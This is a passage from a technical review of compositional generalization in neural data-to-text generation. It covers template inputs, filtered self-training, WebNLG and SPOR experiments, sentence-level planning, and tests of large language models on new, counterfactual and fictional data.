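The human reply begins, "No, leave the jacket at home because it isn't cold today", then mentions the humidity and rain. "There won't be cold" is poor English, but it contains a verb, a negation and a conjunction that the plain tree lacks. People still have to write the templates by hand, but they don't need one for each structure because the number of templates grows with the number of units.

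With 250 training examples, templates raised tree accuracy on unseen validation structures from 8.77% to 26.3%, but almost three quarters of the outputs still failed. Across the four training sets, accuracy remained 41% to 65% lower on unseen structures than on seen ones.

Heidari, Einolghozati and colleagues (2021), in *Getting to Production with Few-shot Natural Language Generation Models*, found that text-like inputs helped on similar weather data, using human judgements instead of tree accuracy. Their templates were terser, similar to "inform sun, on Saturday but inform rain, on Sunday". They trained BART on 250 weather examples and data from three other domains, and added self-training. The table gives the share of 493 replies that annotators judged both correct and grammatical.

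| Input | Output | 250 weather examples | All human-written data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | Text with brackets | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| Tree | Plain text | 79.9% | 90.9% |
| Template | Plain text | 84.0% | 88.9% |

The last column comes from a smaller version of BART. More than half of the gain with 250 examples came from no longer requiring BART to write brackets, which are as unfamiliar from pretraining as the tree-shaped input. With all the data, the gain disappeared, presumably because thousands of examples are enough to learn an unfamiliar format. The test set was deliberately harder than real use. On 800 inputs that resembled the expected traffic, a similar model trained with few examples got 97.8% right.

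Templates also handle part of the composition. In the jacket example, the program joins the recommendation to the reason with "because" and chooses a verb for each act, so the network only has to smooth the result. Some of the improvement may therefore come from these hand-written rules, and not only from better use of pretraining.

### A filter trained on damaged texts

To narrow the remaining gap, Mehta and colleagues used self-training on the roughly 24,000 examples left over from the Weather training set, without their human-written texts. T5-small generated new texts from template inputs, and a second neural model filtered them.

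This filter was based on BLEURT, a pretrained model for scoring generated texts. Mehta and colleagues retrained it to predict whether a text matches the template version of its input. The human texts served as good examples, with a score of 1. Some of the bad examples, with a score of 0, came from a program that damaged the human texts by dropping or repeating phrases, swapping words or changing digits, so that a high of 74 degrees might become 78. Other bad examples were texts that belonged to similar inputs, to represent hallucination, and the templates themselves, to represent bad grammar. Only texts that scored at least 0.99 entered the next round of training. Unlike a comparison of brackets, this filter takes the words into account and also works for data without brackets.

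The table shows tree accuracy on the unseen test structures, with template inputs in every case. The unfiltered version used the same number of synthetic texts, chosen at random.

| Human-written examples | No self-training | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 29.83% | 31.37% | 43.68% |
| 500 | 46.58% | 49.91% | 55.30% |
| 750 | 54.02% | 54.19% | 58.89% |
| 1,000 | 55.64% | 60.09% | 62.48% |
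| 16,816 (same 1,000 structures) | 65.47% | – | – |

When the generator started from 250 examples but the filter was trained on 1,000, the result rose further, to 47.44%. With 1,000 examples, self-training came within three points of training on all 16,816. But the comparison favours self-training, because its inputs covered the 1,000 structures and the rest of the training data, which probably included some of the structures in the unseen test set. For the self-trained generator, "unseen" therefore means that no human-written text with that structure was available.

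The headline figures in the paper's abstract are relative changes from the best cases. The "46%+" improvement in tree accuracy is the filtered result with 250 examples, a gain of 13.85 percentage points. With 1,000 examples, the relative gain was 12.3%. The "73%+" reduction in slot error rate comes from the virtual-assistant dialogues, where the share of texts with a wrong or missing value in unfamiliar services fell from 19.93% to 5.39% with 558 training examples. Kale and Rastogi had reported a rate of only 3.6% over their whole test set, using T5-small, templates and the same number of examples, without self-training. Mehta and colleagues used a different release of T5-small and processed far fewer examples per training step, so their baseline may have been unusually weak.

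Human ratings of the weather replies also suggest a smaller effect. Annotators rated 200 replies from each test set, comparing models trained on 250 examples with the one trained on 16,816.

| Model | Accurate, seen structures | Accurate, unseen structures |
|---|---|---|
| 250 examples | 94% | 79% |
| 250 examples with self-training | 93% | 80% |
| 16,816 examples | 95% | 86% |

The drop from seen to unseen structures is much smaller than in tree accuracy, so many outputs with faulty brackets evidently read as correct replies. Self-training made the replies for unseen structures significantly more grammatical and natural but changed their accuracy by only one point.

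The annotators were sometimes too generous, however. In one case, a user asked for the next morning's temperature, and the input gave a range of 76 to 80 degrees. The model trained on 250 examples wrote "Expect partly cloudy skies and tomorrow morning" twice and gave no temperature, but the annotators still marked the reply as accurate. They did reject another of its replies, which described "cloudy hail" in Oxford when the input specified clouds and heavy freezing rain. The true error rate on unseen structures probably lies between the two measures.

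### Unseen pairs of topic and length

In *PCFG-based Natural Language Interface Improves Generalization for Controlled Text Generation*, Zhang, Glass and He (2022) report an experiment with almost no loss on unseen combinations. Their inputs were commands, generated by a grammar in many wordings, that asked for a text with two properties, such as a short news report about sports. The commands did not specify the facts, so the task was not data-to-text generation.

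They compared two generators built on GPT-2 small. The first simply received the command and continued with the text. The second used a classifier to guide the choice of every word:

```
score of next word = p(word | text so far) × p(command fits | text so far + word)
```

To create unseen combinations, the researchers removed the length from every training command for one topic. When the topic was sports, for example, the generators still trained on sports reports and on requests for short texts, but never on a request for a short sports report. The researchers then tested them on requests for that topic at a given length. They repeated this for each topic, and did the same with ratings in Yelp reviews. The table shows the share of texts with both properties right.

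| Data | Generator | All combinations in training | Combination withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | Command only | 61.2% | 59.3% |
| News | Classifier-guided | 91.4% | 54.8% |
| Reviews | Command only | 54.7% | 53.7% |
| Reviews | Classifier-guided | 64.0% | 4.6% |

The guided generator's news reports also became much less fluent, probably because its classifier had never processed a command with the withheld pair, so its estimates, which influenced every word, were unreliable. The simpler generator lost one or two points. The contrast between the two is clear on reviews, but on the news data the simpler generator started much lower and had less room to fall, and the two ended up only about five points apart on the withheld combinations.

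The evidence only partly supports crediting natural language for both this result and the gain from templates. Both of Zhang and colleagues' generators received commands in ordinary English and one of them collapsed, so wording cannot explain the difference between them. The researchers did not run this test with coded labels in place of sentences, and it remains unknown whether the successful generator needed the sentences. For the weather trees, Mehta and colleagues changed the wording while keeping the model and the data the same, and accuracy tripled. Wording clearly matters there, although most of the gap remained.

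The tasks also differ in how much the parts of an input depend on each other. Topic mainly affects which words a text contains, and length affects when it stops, so a generator can satisfy each almost independently. The news data has only 12 pairs of topic and length, and the training texts included sports reports of every length, though no command mentioned their length. In a weather tree, "cold" has to appear negated inside the reason for leaving the jacket at home, while the rain belongs in a separate statement. A generator can handle each unit correctly on its own and still combine them wrongly.

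Zhang and colleagues also removed both the name and the texts of a news topic from training. The command-only generator then produced the requested topic in 22.2% of cases, compared with 96.7% for topics it had learned. Natural language made it possible to request an unseen topic, but this model was far worse at producing one than at producing a new pair of familiar attributes.

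## Variety of combinations against number of examples, 2023 to 2024

When T5 was trained to describe tree-structured weather data in text, its handling of unseen tree structures improved more from a fourfold increase in the number of structures than from a 17-fold increase in examples of the same structures. This suggested that the variety of a training set matters more than its size. In a 2023 study of compositional generalization, Xu and colleagues compared variety and size on WebNLG.

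### One example per combination

The researchers fine-tuned T5-base on different parts of the WebNLG training set and tested each version on the original test sets, whose inputs have one to seven triples. They capped the size of the training inputs at limits ranging from two triples to seven. Within each limit, they either kept all examples or drew one at random for each combination. They defined a combination by its predicates alone, so the reduced set keeps only one of the many examples that give an astronaut's birthplace and birth date.

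The table shows OK-percent, the share of outputs that passed every automatic check for omissions and hallucinations, on domains that occur in training.

| Largest training input | Distinct combinations | One example of each | All examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 triples | 553 | 36.56 | 43.87 (7,712 examples) |
| 3 triples | 987 | 47.79 | 68.07 (11,350 examples) |
| 4 triples | 1,477 | 64.16 | 76.52 (14,744 examples) |
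| 7 triples | 2,203 | 78.37 | 78.27 (18,101 examples) |

T5 scored 78.37 with 2,203 examples of up to seven triples, but 43.87 with 7,712 examples of at most two, so the number of examples was not decisive. The total number of triples doesn't explain the gap either, since the smaller set contains about 8,000 and the larger one between 7,700 and 15,400. In the last row, where the combinations stay the same and only the number of examples changes, eight times as many examples changed the score by 0.1 points, or about one output in a thousand.

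The pattern was similar on new domains, where T5 scored 64.31 with the 2,203 examples and 43.43 with the 7,712. (These figures come from the paper's appendix. A table in its main text repeats results from another experiment in place of some of them.)

Xu and colleagues concluded from the last row that keeping one example per combination does little harm. In the middle rows, however, adding more examples of the same combinations raised OK-percent by 20 points when the largest training input had three triples and by 12 points when it had four. Extra examples also brought the wording closer to the human texts, even in the last row, where BLEU rose from 58.98 to 65.01. The extra examples stopped improving faithfulness once the training inputs were as large as the test inputs.

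The main weakness of the comparison is that the 7,712 examples lack large inputs as well as a variety of combinations, so T5 never had to write about more than two facts. After this training it wrote an average of 1.07 sentences per text, compared with 1.42 after training on the 2,203 examples and 1.37 in the human texts. Across the eight training sets, OK-percent rises almost in step with the number of sentences. T5 may have learned to stop after two facts, which is a different failure from being unable to combine birthplace with occupation. A cleaner experiment would use only inputs of one size, say three triples, and vary the number of different sets among them, but Xu and colleagues did not run one.

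Their scores also pool small and large test inputs. A test input with one or two triples can contain nothing new to a network trained on such inputs, so the score on the large ones is probably much lower than 43.87.

### The same question in other tasks

Zhou, Jiang and Bansal (2023), in *Data Factors for Better Compositional Generalization*, separated variety from quantity more directly. They trained small Transformers from scratch on semantic parsing, which turns sentences into formal commands or queries, the reverse of data-to-text generation. When they increased the number of different basic words in the training data but kept the number of examples the same, accuracy on a set of artificial commands rose from 73.02% to 96.09%. Adding more examples as well raised it to 99.38%.

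On human-written geography questions, however, increasing the number of basic words alone lowered accuracy from 45.92% to 43.55%. Accuracy rose, to 47.85%, only when the number of examples increased as well. Spreading a fixed number of examples over more words leaves fewer for each word, which may be too few when the language is varied. WebNLG's texts are also human-written, so cutting examples too far could hurt results there too.

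Zhou and colleagues attribute the benefit of variety to the difficulty of memorizing varied data. A network can fit its training data by storing each input with its output or by learning how the parts combine. Every new pattern makes storing harder but requires no change to a rule that already works. Increasing the repetition of examples during training had the opposite effect, and accuracy on the geography questions fell from 42.37% to 24.84%.

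Later studies also found that variety mattered more than quantity, or independently of it. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) studied image recognition. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues studied image generation in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026), and Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo studied semantic parsing in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026).

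Training on small combinations can improve a model's handling of larger ones. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), researchers fine-tuned models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on texts that each displayed two or three language skills, such as using a rhetorical device or common-sense reasoning. The models became noticeably better at writing texts that displayed four or five skills. These models were far larger than T5-base, and they could choose content to suit the required skills, whereas a data-to-text generator has to state the facts it receives.

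### Writing one sentence at a time

If a generator can handle two triples but not seven, one remedy is to split the seven into smaller groups. *Step-by-Step* had done this in 2019. Its program listed every way of dividing the triples into sentences and ordering them, and scored each plan with statistics from the training texts. A neural network then wrote each sentence separately. The paper's first author checked 440 triples by hand, without knowing which system had produced which text. The system omitted six triples and repeated or invented three facts. A strong network that wrote the whole text at once omitted 41 triples and repeated or invented 29 facts. Both networks had trained on inputs of all sizes, so splitting helped even without a gap between training and test sizes.

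Listing every plan soon becomes impractical, though. One input with four triples had 1,295 possible plans, and one with five had 9,460. Xu and colleagues avoid the list by asking only which predicates belong in the same sentence:

1. A program compares each triple in a training input with each sentence of the human text and assigns the triple to the sentence with the highest BLEU score. This gives groups of predicates that people expressed together.
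2. It calculates a weight for every pair of predicates, based on how often the two share a sentence. Triples that have no subject or object in common get a weight of zero.
3. For a new input, it first tries a single group, then two groups, then three, using a clustering algorithm that keeps strongly connected predicates together. It stops as soon as every pair within a group has a weight above a threshold, which the researchers chose on validation data.
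4. It puts first the group whose predicates most often appear in opening sentences. The next group is always the one that shares the most subjects and objects with the group before it.
5. T5 writes a text for each group, and the program joins the texts.

The simplest version of the weight is

```
weight(A, B) = times A and B share a sentence / (times A occurs + times B occurs)
```

Suppose that, in the training data, birthPlace occurs 60 times, birthDate 40 times and occupation 20 times. With invented counts for shared sentences, the weights are

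```
birthPlace, birthDate     30 / (60 + 40) = 0.30
birthPlace, occupation     4 / (60 + 20) = 0.05
birthDate, occupation      3 / (40 + 20) = 0.05
```

The highest possible weight is 0.5, for two predicates that always occur together. If the threshold is 0.1, a single group fails because the two weights of 0.05 are below it. With two groups, birthPlace and birthDate are in one and occupation is in the other. For the astronaut John E Blaha, T5 might then write "John E Blaha was born in San Antonio on 26 August 1942. John E Blaha worked as a fighter pilot."

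The program checks only pairs, so a group of three predicates can pass even if those three never occurred together in training. Counting also fails for new predicates, since their weights are always zero. Xu and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network to predict whether two predicates should share a sentence, based on their names. In a third version, they trained this network further by rewarding it for groups that made the human sentences more probable under T5.

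They had planned to use a T5 model trained on single sentences for step 5, but this lowered BLEU, so they used the ordinary T5 from the baseline. Any difference in the results therefore comes from dividing the input and not from a better generator. They also tested groups chosen at random. The table gives results on familiar domains, using all training examples up to the stated size.

| Method | OK-percent, up to 2 triples | BLEU, up to 2 triples | OK-percent, up to 7 triples | BLEU, up to 7 triples |
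|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input at once | 43.87 | 52.54 | 78.27 | 65.01 |
| Random groups | 69.00 | 53.27 | 82.39 | 54.77 |
| Counted weights | 74.97 | 53.40 | 79.30 | 64.77 |
| Predicted weights | 75.08 | 53.87 | 78.78 | 65.04 |
| Predicted weights with reward | 74.25 | 54.56 | 78.99 | 65.01 |

With training inputs of at most two triples, predicted weights raised OK-percent by 31.2 points. This appears in the paper's abstract as a 31% improvement, but the relative improvement is 71%. With the full training set, the learned groups raised the score by only about a point. The test combinations were more likely to be familiar in that case, so the program usually did not split the input.

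### Fewer omissions, more repetition

Xu and colleagues also rated outputs by hand, from 0 (worst) to 2 (best), for 30 inputs with at least five triples, again after training on inputs with at most two. For omissions, 2 means that the text covers every triple, 1 that it misses one, and 0 that it misses more than one.

| Method | Omission | Hallucination | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input at once | 0.13 | 1.80 | 2.00 |
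| Random groups | 1.17 | 1.80 | 1.17 |
| Predicted weights with reward | 1.67 | 1.93 | 1.10 |

An average of 0.13 means that at least 87% of the ratings were zero, so nearly all of T5's texts missed two or more triples. Hallucination was a much smaller problem. *Probing Omissions and Distortions in Transformer-based RDF-to-Text Models* (2024) likewise found that BART and T5, fine-tuned on a larger release of WebNLG, omitted more facts on kinds of input not found in training.

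One of the paper's randomly picked examples has six triples about the astronaut Buzz Aldrin. T5's output stated only that he was born in Glen Ridge and was in the crew of Apollo 11. The split version also included his nationality, degree, occupation and selection by NASA, in three sentences that all began with "buzz aldrin". This kind of repetition accounts for the low scores in the last column. T5 writes each sentence without access to the others, so it has no information showing that "he" could replace the name. *Step-by-Step* had the same problem. Xu and colleagues suggest letting each sentence depend on the earlier ones, which would probably reduce repetition but would also make each step's input larger again.

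Splitting can also prevent the model from attaching a fact to the wrong entity. T5 had placed the bronze monument in Istanbul instead of Izmir. The split version correctly placed it in Izmir and stated in a separate sentence that Istanbul is Turkey's largest city.

### Why random groups work

Random grouping achieved 25.1 points of the 31.2-point gain, or four fifths of it. This method picks a number of groups at random and assigns each predicate to one of them, so it often separates related facts and joins unrelated ones. But it also makes the inputs smaller. A set of four triples may become two sets of two, and T5 had trained on thousands of inputs that size.

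This suggests that most of T5's difficulty in this experiment came from the number of facts and not from which facts occurred together. Xu and colleagues' comparison of the groups with those in human texts supports this reading. On a scale of agreement from 0 to 1, two human texts for the same input scored 0.70 on average. After training on at most two triples, the version with the reward scored 0.48, not far above the 0.41 for random groups. With the full training set it reached 0.64, but splitting then made little difference. The learned groups therefore helped most when they were only slightly more like human groups than random groups were.

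On new domains, the method using counted weights had the highest OK-percent, although its rule was the crudest. Counted weights are zero for any unknown predicate, so this method tends to give each new fact its own sentence. After training on inputs of at most two triples, it scored 77.22, against 76.66 for predicted weights, 64.09 for random groups and 43.43 for the whole input. Its BLEU score, 38.78, was the lowest of all the methods.

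Some of the advantage of short sentences may come from the metric, since a text with one short sentence per fact closely resembles the template sentences that OK-percent uses for comparison. Dušek and Kasner also found that their metric tends to accept accurate but badly organized texts, which human judges mark down. With the full training set, random groups had the best OK-percent in the table but lost ten BLEU points. BLEU is probably the better guide here to what a reader would prefer, because random grouping splits up sentences that people would write as one.

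The improvement is not just an artefact, because human raters also found far fewer omissions with random groups than with the whole input. They found fewer still with learned groups, so the choice of groups did matter on these large inputs, though less than splitting itself.

### Training sets with matched units

Xu and Wang (2024), in *SPOR*, tried to change the combinations in the training data while keeping the units the same. *SPOR* stands for four tests: systematicity (new combinations of known units), productivity (larger inputs than in training), order invariance (the same facts in a different order) and rule learnability (copying names and numbers from the input). They used a newer release of WebNLG and the cleaned version of E2E.

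For systematicity, they first set aside test inputs and then built two training sets. Both contain every unit of the test inputs, but one contains no two of these units together. In a simplified example, with letters for units:

```
test input                 {A, B, C}
training, no test pairs    {A, D}  {B, E}  {C, F}
training, some test pairs  {A, B, G, H}  {C, F}
```

The program starts with the set that has no test pairs and replaces groups of examples with single examples that contain such pairs. It accepts a replacement only if every test unit still occurs in training and the test units' frequencies stay close to the original. On E2E, the test units occur a total of 3,298 times in both the starting set and the final set, which has 2,670 test pairs.

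Xu and Wang fine-tuned three older models with fewer than a billion parameters and three larger language models, repeating each run three times. The table gives PARENT scores, which compare each output with both the input and the human texts.

| Model | Parameters | E2E, no pairs | E2E, some pairs | WebNLG, no pairs | WebNLG, some pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large | 406 million | 50.49 | 52.63 | 64.44 | 64.80 |
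| T5-large | 738 million | 49.19 | 52.76 | 66.14 | 66.54 |
| GPT-2-large | 774 million | 51.82 | 52.95 | 63.98 | 64.93 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 53.06 | 54.22 | 66.87 | 67.09 |
| T5 | 11 billion | 53.78 | 54.72 | 68.93 | 69.07 |
| Llama 2 | 13 billion | 51.28 | 53.35 | 65.87 | 66.18 |

Every model did worse without the pairs, but the largest gap was only 3.57 points, for T5-large on E2E. On WebNLG, all gaps were below one point, and only GPT-2's was significant at the 5% level. Larger models mostly scored higher, but their gaps were not consistently smaller. On E2E, Llama 2's gap was almost twice GPT-2's. The gap shrank from 3.57 points for T5-large to 0.94 for the larger version of T5, though the larger version also seems to have had extra training on written instructions.

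The productivity test resembles Xu and colleagues' experiment but gives both training sets the same number of units. In one WebNLG comparison, the first training set has 681 inputs of one to three triples, and the second has 274 inputs of one to seven. Both contain 1,352 triples. On test inputs with four or more triples, T5-large scored 68.24 with the first set and 69.82 with the second, even though the second has fewer than half as many examples. The largest gap was on E2E, where GPT-2 scored 57.81 when trained without large inputs and 62.89 when trained with them. For most models, the gap narrowed when the first training set included inputs of up to five units.

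The other two tests concern problems that can occur even with familiar combinations. To test order invariance, each model was given every test input in two random orders. On WebNLG, T5-large included all the facts in both texts in 97.56% of cases, and GPT-2 did so in 90.55%. On E2E, GPT-2's rate was only 74.37%. Even Llama 2 mentioned that a coffee shop was not family-friendly when given the input in one order but left this out when given another. The check searches for names and values, so it would not detect a fact attributed to the wrong entity.

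To test rule learnability, Xu and Wang replaced names with labels such as "Entity 1" and numbers with labels such as "Value B". On E2E, Mistral copied the labels correctly in 99.35% of outputs and BART in only 29.26%. One incorrect output gave a rating of "5 out of 5" where the input had only a label for the value. On WebNLG, the three larger models had 78% to 80% correct, compared with 89% for T5-large. Some of their errors were good guesses. Given an abbreviation, a founding year and a serial number, one model replaced the label with the journal's real name, the American Journal of Mathematics. This counts as a hallucination because the name was not in the input.

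### Why the gaps in SPOR are small

On weather trees, T5's accuracy was 35 to 44 points lower on unseen structures than on seen ones. The gaps in SPOR look tiny by comparison, and much of the difference comes from the metric. Tree accuracy counts an output as wrong if it has a single wrong bracket, while PARENT gives partial credit. In Dhingra and colleagues' formula for PARENT, omitting one of five values lowers the input-coverage part by at most a fifth and may barely change the other parts.

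Xu and colleagues scored the same outputs with both OK-percent and PARENT. T5 trained on 7,712 small examples and T5 trained on 2,203 more varied ones differed by 34.5 points on OK-percent but only 1.8 on PARENT. A gap of two or three PARENT points can therefore accompany a large difference in how many texts are fully correct.

A gap in PARENT scores can also reflect style alone. When trained without the test pairs, Llama 2 wrote "Wildwood is a restaurant providing French food It is located in the riverside", followed by a third short sentence. This text states every fact in the input but scored 24.93, against 59.89 for a single smooth sentence with the same content. In another of Xu and Wang's examples, a text that omitted the main ingredient of a Malaysian dish lost only 17 points. The PARENT gaps in SPOR thus mix omissions with clumsy wording, and the published averages do not separate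 the two.

The data also make the test easier than its name suggests. Xu and Wang treat a whole triple as one unit, so their first training set can't contain Blaha's birthplace together with Blaha's occupation if both are in a test input, but it can contain another astronaut's birthplace and occupation. A model can learn the sentence pattern from that example and insert Blaha's details, and under Xu and colleagues' definition the combination would not be new. The weather experiment compared structures without their values, so an unseen tree had an arrangement that T5 had not been trained to express for any city or date.

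The two training sets in SPOR also differ in the number and size of their examples. On E2E, the set without test pairs has 3,351 examples with about four units each, and the set with test pairs has 1,390 examples with about five. More examples may help models trained on the first set, and larger inputs may help those trained on the second, so the two differences could partly cancel out. The second set also contains only some of the possible pairs of test units, so the comparison is between training on none of these pairs and training on some of them, rather than all of them.

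Xu and Wang also reported the best test score among the versions saved during training, so the score for a model trained without test pairs comes from the version that happened to generalize best. In the weather experiment, selection instead favoured versions that did well on seen structures.

Finally, it is easier to generate correct text from triples than from trees. Each triple specifies its own subject and predicate, and the facts can usually come in any order, so a model can be faithful by stating them one after another. The result may be as stiff as the text about Wildwood, but it is correct. A plain list of the facts in a weather tree would fail because it would lose the relations between them.

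## Large language models on unfamiliar data, 2023 to 2026

Xu and Wang could keep chosen pairs of units out of the training data because they fine-tuned every model themselves. From 2023, many researchers skipped fine-tuning, because a large language model trained to follow instructions can describe data in response to a written request, or prompt, without any human-written examples of the task. These researchers had no control over the training data and usually no access to it.

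### Undisclosed training data

Nobody can establish that a combination is absent from a model's training data without access to that data, which developers rarely publish. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) surveys methods for finding test data in training data and reviews the top ten models on a public leaderboard. None met the most basic requirement of one group of methods, which appears to be access to the training data, though some developers disclosed when they stopped collecting data.

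*An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a way to look for test questions that a model may have seen in training, without access to its training data. The researchers searched the web and a public archive of web pages for the questions of six multiple-choice tests. They found between 1% and 47% of the questions, depending on the test. Prior exposure clearly raised accuracy on two of the tests but had little effect on a third. Such a search misses private databases and texts that developers commission from crowd workers. Test data can also reach a developer through its users. Dušek (2026) reports in the talk *How (Not) to Find Errors in LLM Outputs* that more than 200 language benchmarks leaked to ChatGPT through its web interface in its first year.

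WebNLG has been public since 2017, so a language model's training data may include its test inputs and the human-written texts paired with them. Even if a developer removed the dataset, the training data could still include Wikipedia, the source of WebNLG's facts, where many of them appear together in good prose.

To test language models on data they have not seen, some researchers collect data newer than the model, and others alter facts so that no existing text states them. But a new weather report has new values under familiar labels, and an altered input may pair a well-known singer with someone else's birth year. In both cases, the labels or predicates can still form an ordinary set. Researchers can therefore learn little from these tests about how models handle new combinations of predicates, which Xu, Titov and Lapata had studied on WebNLG.

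### Data newer than the model

In *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, Kasner and Dušek (2024) used a program that downloads current records from public sources. Between November 2023 and January 2024, they collected 100 test inputs on each of five topics: weather forecasts, mobile phones, ice hockey games, health statistics and entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts. They gave these to Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr, three downloadable models with 7 billion parameters each, and asked for a short paragraph that added nothing to the data.

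There were no human-written texts for these inputs, so crowd workers and, separately, GPT-4 compared each output with its data and marked the faulty words. In one example, the data describe a Nokia phone that comes in black, blue and grey and has a display of 320 by 240 pixels. A text that gives the display as 320 by 320 contradicts the data. A statement that Nokia makes the phone in Finland has no basis in the data, and "available in black color" is misleading because it suggests there are no other colours.

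The crowd workers found at least one error in 76% to 86% of the texts, depending on the model, and GPT-4 found errors in 89% to 94%. GPT-3.5, a commercial model, made errors in 60% to 75% of its texts. Omissions did not count as errors, since a weather forecast has to leave out most of the data.

The errors varied with the input. Descriptions of Wikidata entries, which resemble short sets of triples, averaged 0.11 contradictions but 1.01 unsupported claims. Weather forecasts of about 164 tokens had more than eight errors each. Kasner and Dušek also tried putting a sample text in the prompt, but the models copied names from it into descriptions of unrelated data.

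These rates apply to small models from 2023, and Dušek notes that newer models do better. The rates also do not isolate the effect of unseen combinations. Some inputs were thousands of tokens long, mostly numbers, and the models had to condense them. Many of the errors may come from reading and summarizing numbers, which would be difficult even if the training data had included the same weather.

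New data can also make automatic evaluation less reliable. Onderková, Plátek and colleagues (2025), in *FreshTab*, had language models describe tables from recent Wikipedia pages. Automatic metrics rated these texts clearly lower, but human and language-model evaluations did not confirm a decline, so the unfamiliar tables apparently affected the metrics more than the generators. Dušek reports that, on this data, metrics using trained neural models correlated with human judgements at only 0.11, compared with 0.53 for a large language model.

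### Swapped and invented names

A shared task in 2024, organized by a research initiative called GEM (Generation, Evaluation, and Metrics), used altered facts. Each input had two to seven triples and came in three versions:

```
factual          (Barack Obama, birthYear, 1961)
counterfactual   (Lady Gaga, birthYear, 1961)
fictional        (Wonyer Lator, birthYear, 4397)
```

The organizers made the counterfactual version by replacing entities with others of the same category. The name and the year in the example are both familiar, but they don't appear together in any reliable source. A language model supplied the names and values for the fictional version.

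In *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation* (Sedoc, Mille and colleagues, 2025), crowd workers rated the English texts from 1 to 7. The table gives their scores for how well the texts avoided adding information that was not in the input, averaged over WebNLG-style triples and newly collected Wikidata triples.

| System | Method | Factual | Counterfactual | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
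| SaarLST | rules, then Mixtral 8x7B with retrieved examples | 5.88 | 5.33 | 5.76 |
| DipInfo-UniTo | rules and Mistral 7B | 5.82 | 5.54 | 5.43 |
| DCU-NLG-PBN | fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 5.52 | 5.09 | 5.32 |
| RDFpyrealb | rules only | 5.27 | 5.19 | 5.25 |
| OSU CompLing | fine-tuned Llama 2 7B | 4.91 | 4.49 | 4.28 |
| DCU-NLG-Small | rules, then a small T5 | 4.63 | 4.06 | 4.24 |

RDFpyrealb serves as a useful control because it has no stored knowledge about Lady Gaga that could compete with the input. It lost only 0.08 points on counterfactual inputs, while the five systems with a neural component lost 0.28 to 0.57. The raters' reaction to strange content therefore probably explains only a small part of the neural systems' losses. Scores for omissions fell less, by 0.05 to 0.30 points in the neural systems.

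Unfamiliar names also seem to cause errors, separately from the facts a model has stored. DipInfo-UniTo and OSU CompLing did worst on fictional inputs, although no model can have learned a competing birth year for somebody who does not exist.

The new Wikidata triples did not lower the scores of systems that relied mainly on large language models. SaarLST's score for adding no information beyond the triples rose from 5.50 to 5.81, while RDFpyrealb's fell from 5.47 to 5.00 because its rules were less suited to the new predicates. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that the language models had already processed Wikipedia articles with the same facts. If so, the models' training data covered these facts even though the triples were outside WebNLG's domains.

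The raters also scored the original human texts for the factual WebNLG inputs. These texts scored 5.14 for omitting nothing and 5.05 for adding nothing, and five of the seven systems scored higher on both. Human texts can therefore no longer be safely treated as an upper limit for system scores, although clumsy wording may have affected their accuracy ratings.

### Local facts in nine newer models

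The GEM systems used models from 2024 or earlier. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in September 2026 with nine newer models. They took questions that native speakers had written about Czech and Slovak places, people and events, and used a language model to turn the answers into triples. For the counterfactual version, a program replaced subjects and objects at random with others of the same type. For example, the Battle of White Mountain, fought in 1620, was dated 2013.

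Such a swap only creates a new combination of known entities and values. It tests whether a model reproduces an unlikely pairing correctly, but hardly tests whether the model can express two predicates together for the first time.

The data comprised 2,847 inputs of one to nine triples. Each model described every input in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers that is related to Czech and Slovak. Another language model, Kimi K3, served as the judge, meaning that it scored the descriptions for faithfulness. A score of 5 means the text is fully faithful, 4 allows one minor error, and 1 is for texts that are largely unsupported or in the wrong language. The table gives average scores for the inputs that had all three versions.

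| Models | Factual | Fictional | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (two models of about 120 billion parameters) | 4.94 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| Medium (four models) | 4.78 | 4.76 | 4.73 |
| Small (three models, such as Qwen3 1.7B) | 3.80 | 3.75 | 3.73 |
| All | 4.49 | 4.46 | 4.44 |

The counterfactual penalty across all models was 0.049 points, about 1% of the scale. This was statistically significant but too small to matter much in practice.

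Model size made a far larger difference, but mostly because of Upper Sorbian. Without that language, the gap between large and small models shrinks from about 1.2 points to 0.4. The large models scored 4.97 in English and 4.85 in Upper Sorbian, while the small ones scored 4.70 and 1.43. Many of the small models' Upper Sorbian outputs were in another language or only repeated the triples, and the judge had instructions to give both the lowest score. The overall average for small models therefore understates how well they follow the data in languages they can write.

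Faithfulness also declined as the input grew, from 4.53 for one triple to 4.45 for two or three and 4.36 for four to nine, a larger drop than the counterfactual penalty. Qwen3 1.7B fell from 3.69 to 3.25, while gpt-oss-120b, the best model, stayed at about 4.95. Even a generator that handles every triple equally well should score somewhat lower on larger inputs, because a longer text has more chances for an error and a single error lowers the score by a point. The steady score of gpt-oss-120b is therefore impressive, though another judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, recorded a drop from 4.95 to 4.66 on the same texts.

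Kochelka and colleagues also had Kimi sort the errors into types. For the large models, nearly every type occurred in fewer than 1% of outputs. The small models' most common error was writing in the wrong language or leaving the triples unchanged, which occurred in 21% to 35% of outputs. They omitted facts in 7% to 10%, gave the wrong relation between the right entities in 4% to 6%, and reversed relations in about 3%.

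The ranges come from grouping the inputs by whether the generator itself had classified them as factual, counterfactual or fictional. When small models had classified an input as fictional, 12.8% of their texts contained a hallucination, compared with 3.6% for inputs they had classified as factual. This gap may not show that models hallucinate more when they doubt an input, because the small models' classifications were right only 33% to 36% of the time, about as often as guesses. It may simply reflect a difference between Tiny Aya and the other two small models, since Tiny Aya classified 78% of its inputs as fictional and so accounts for roughly four fifths of that group.

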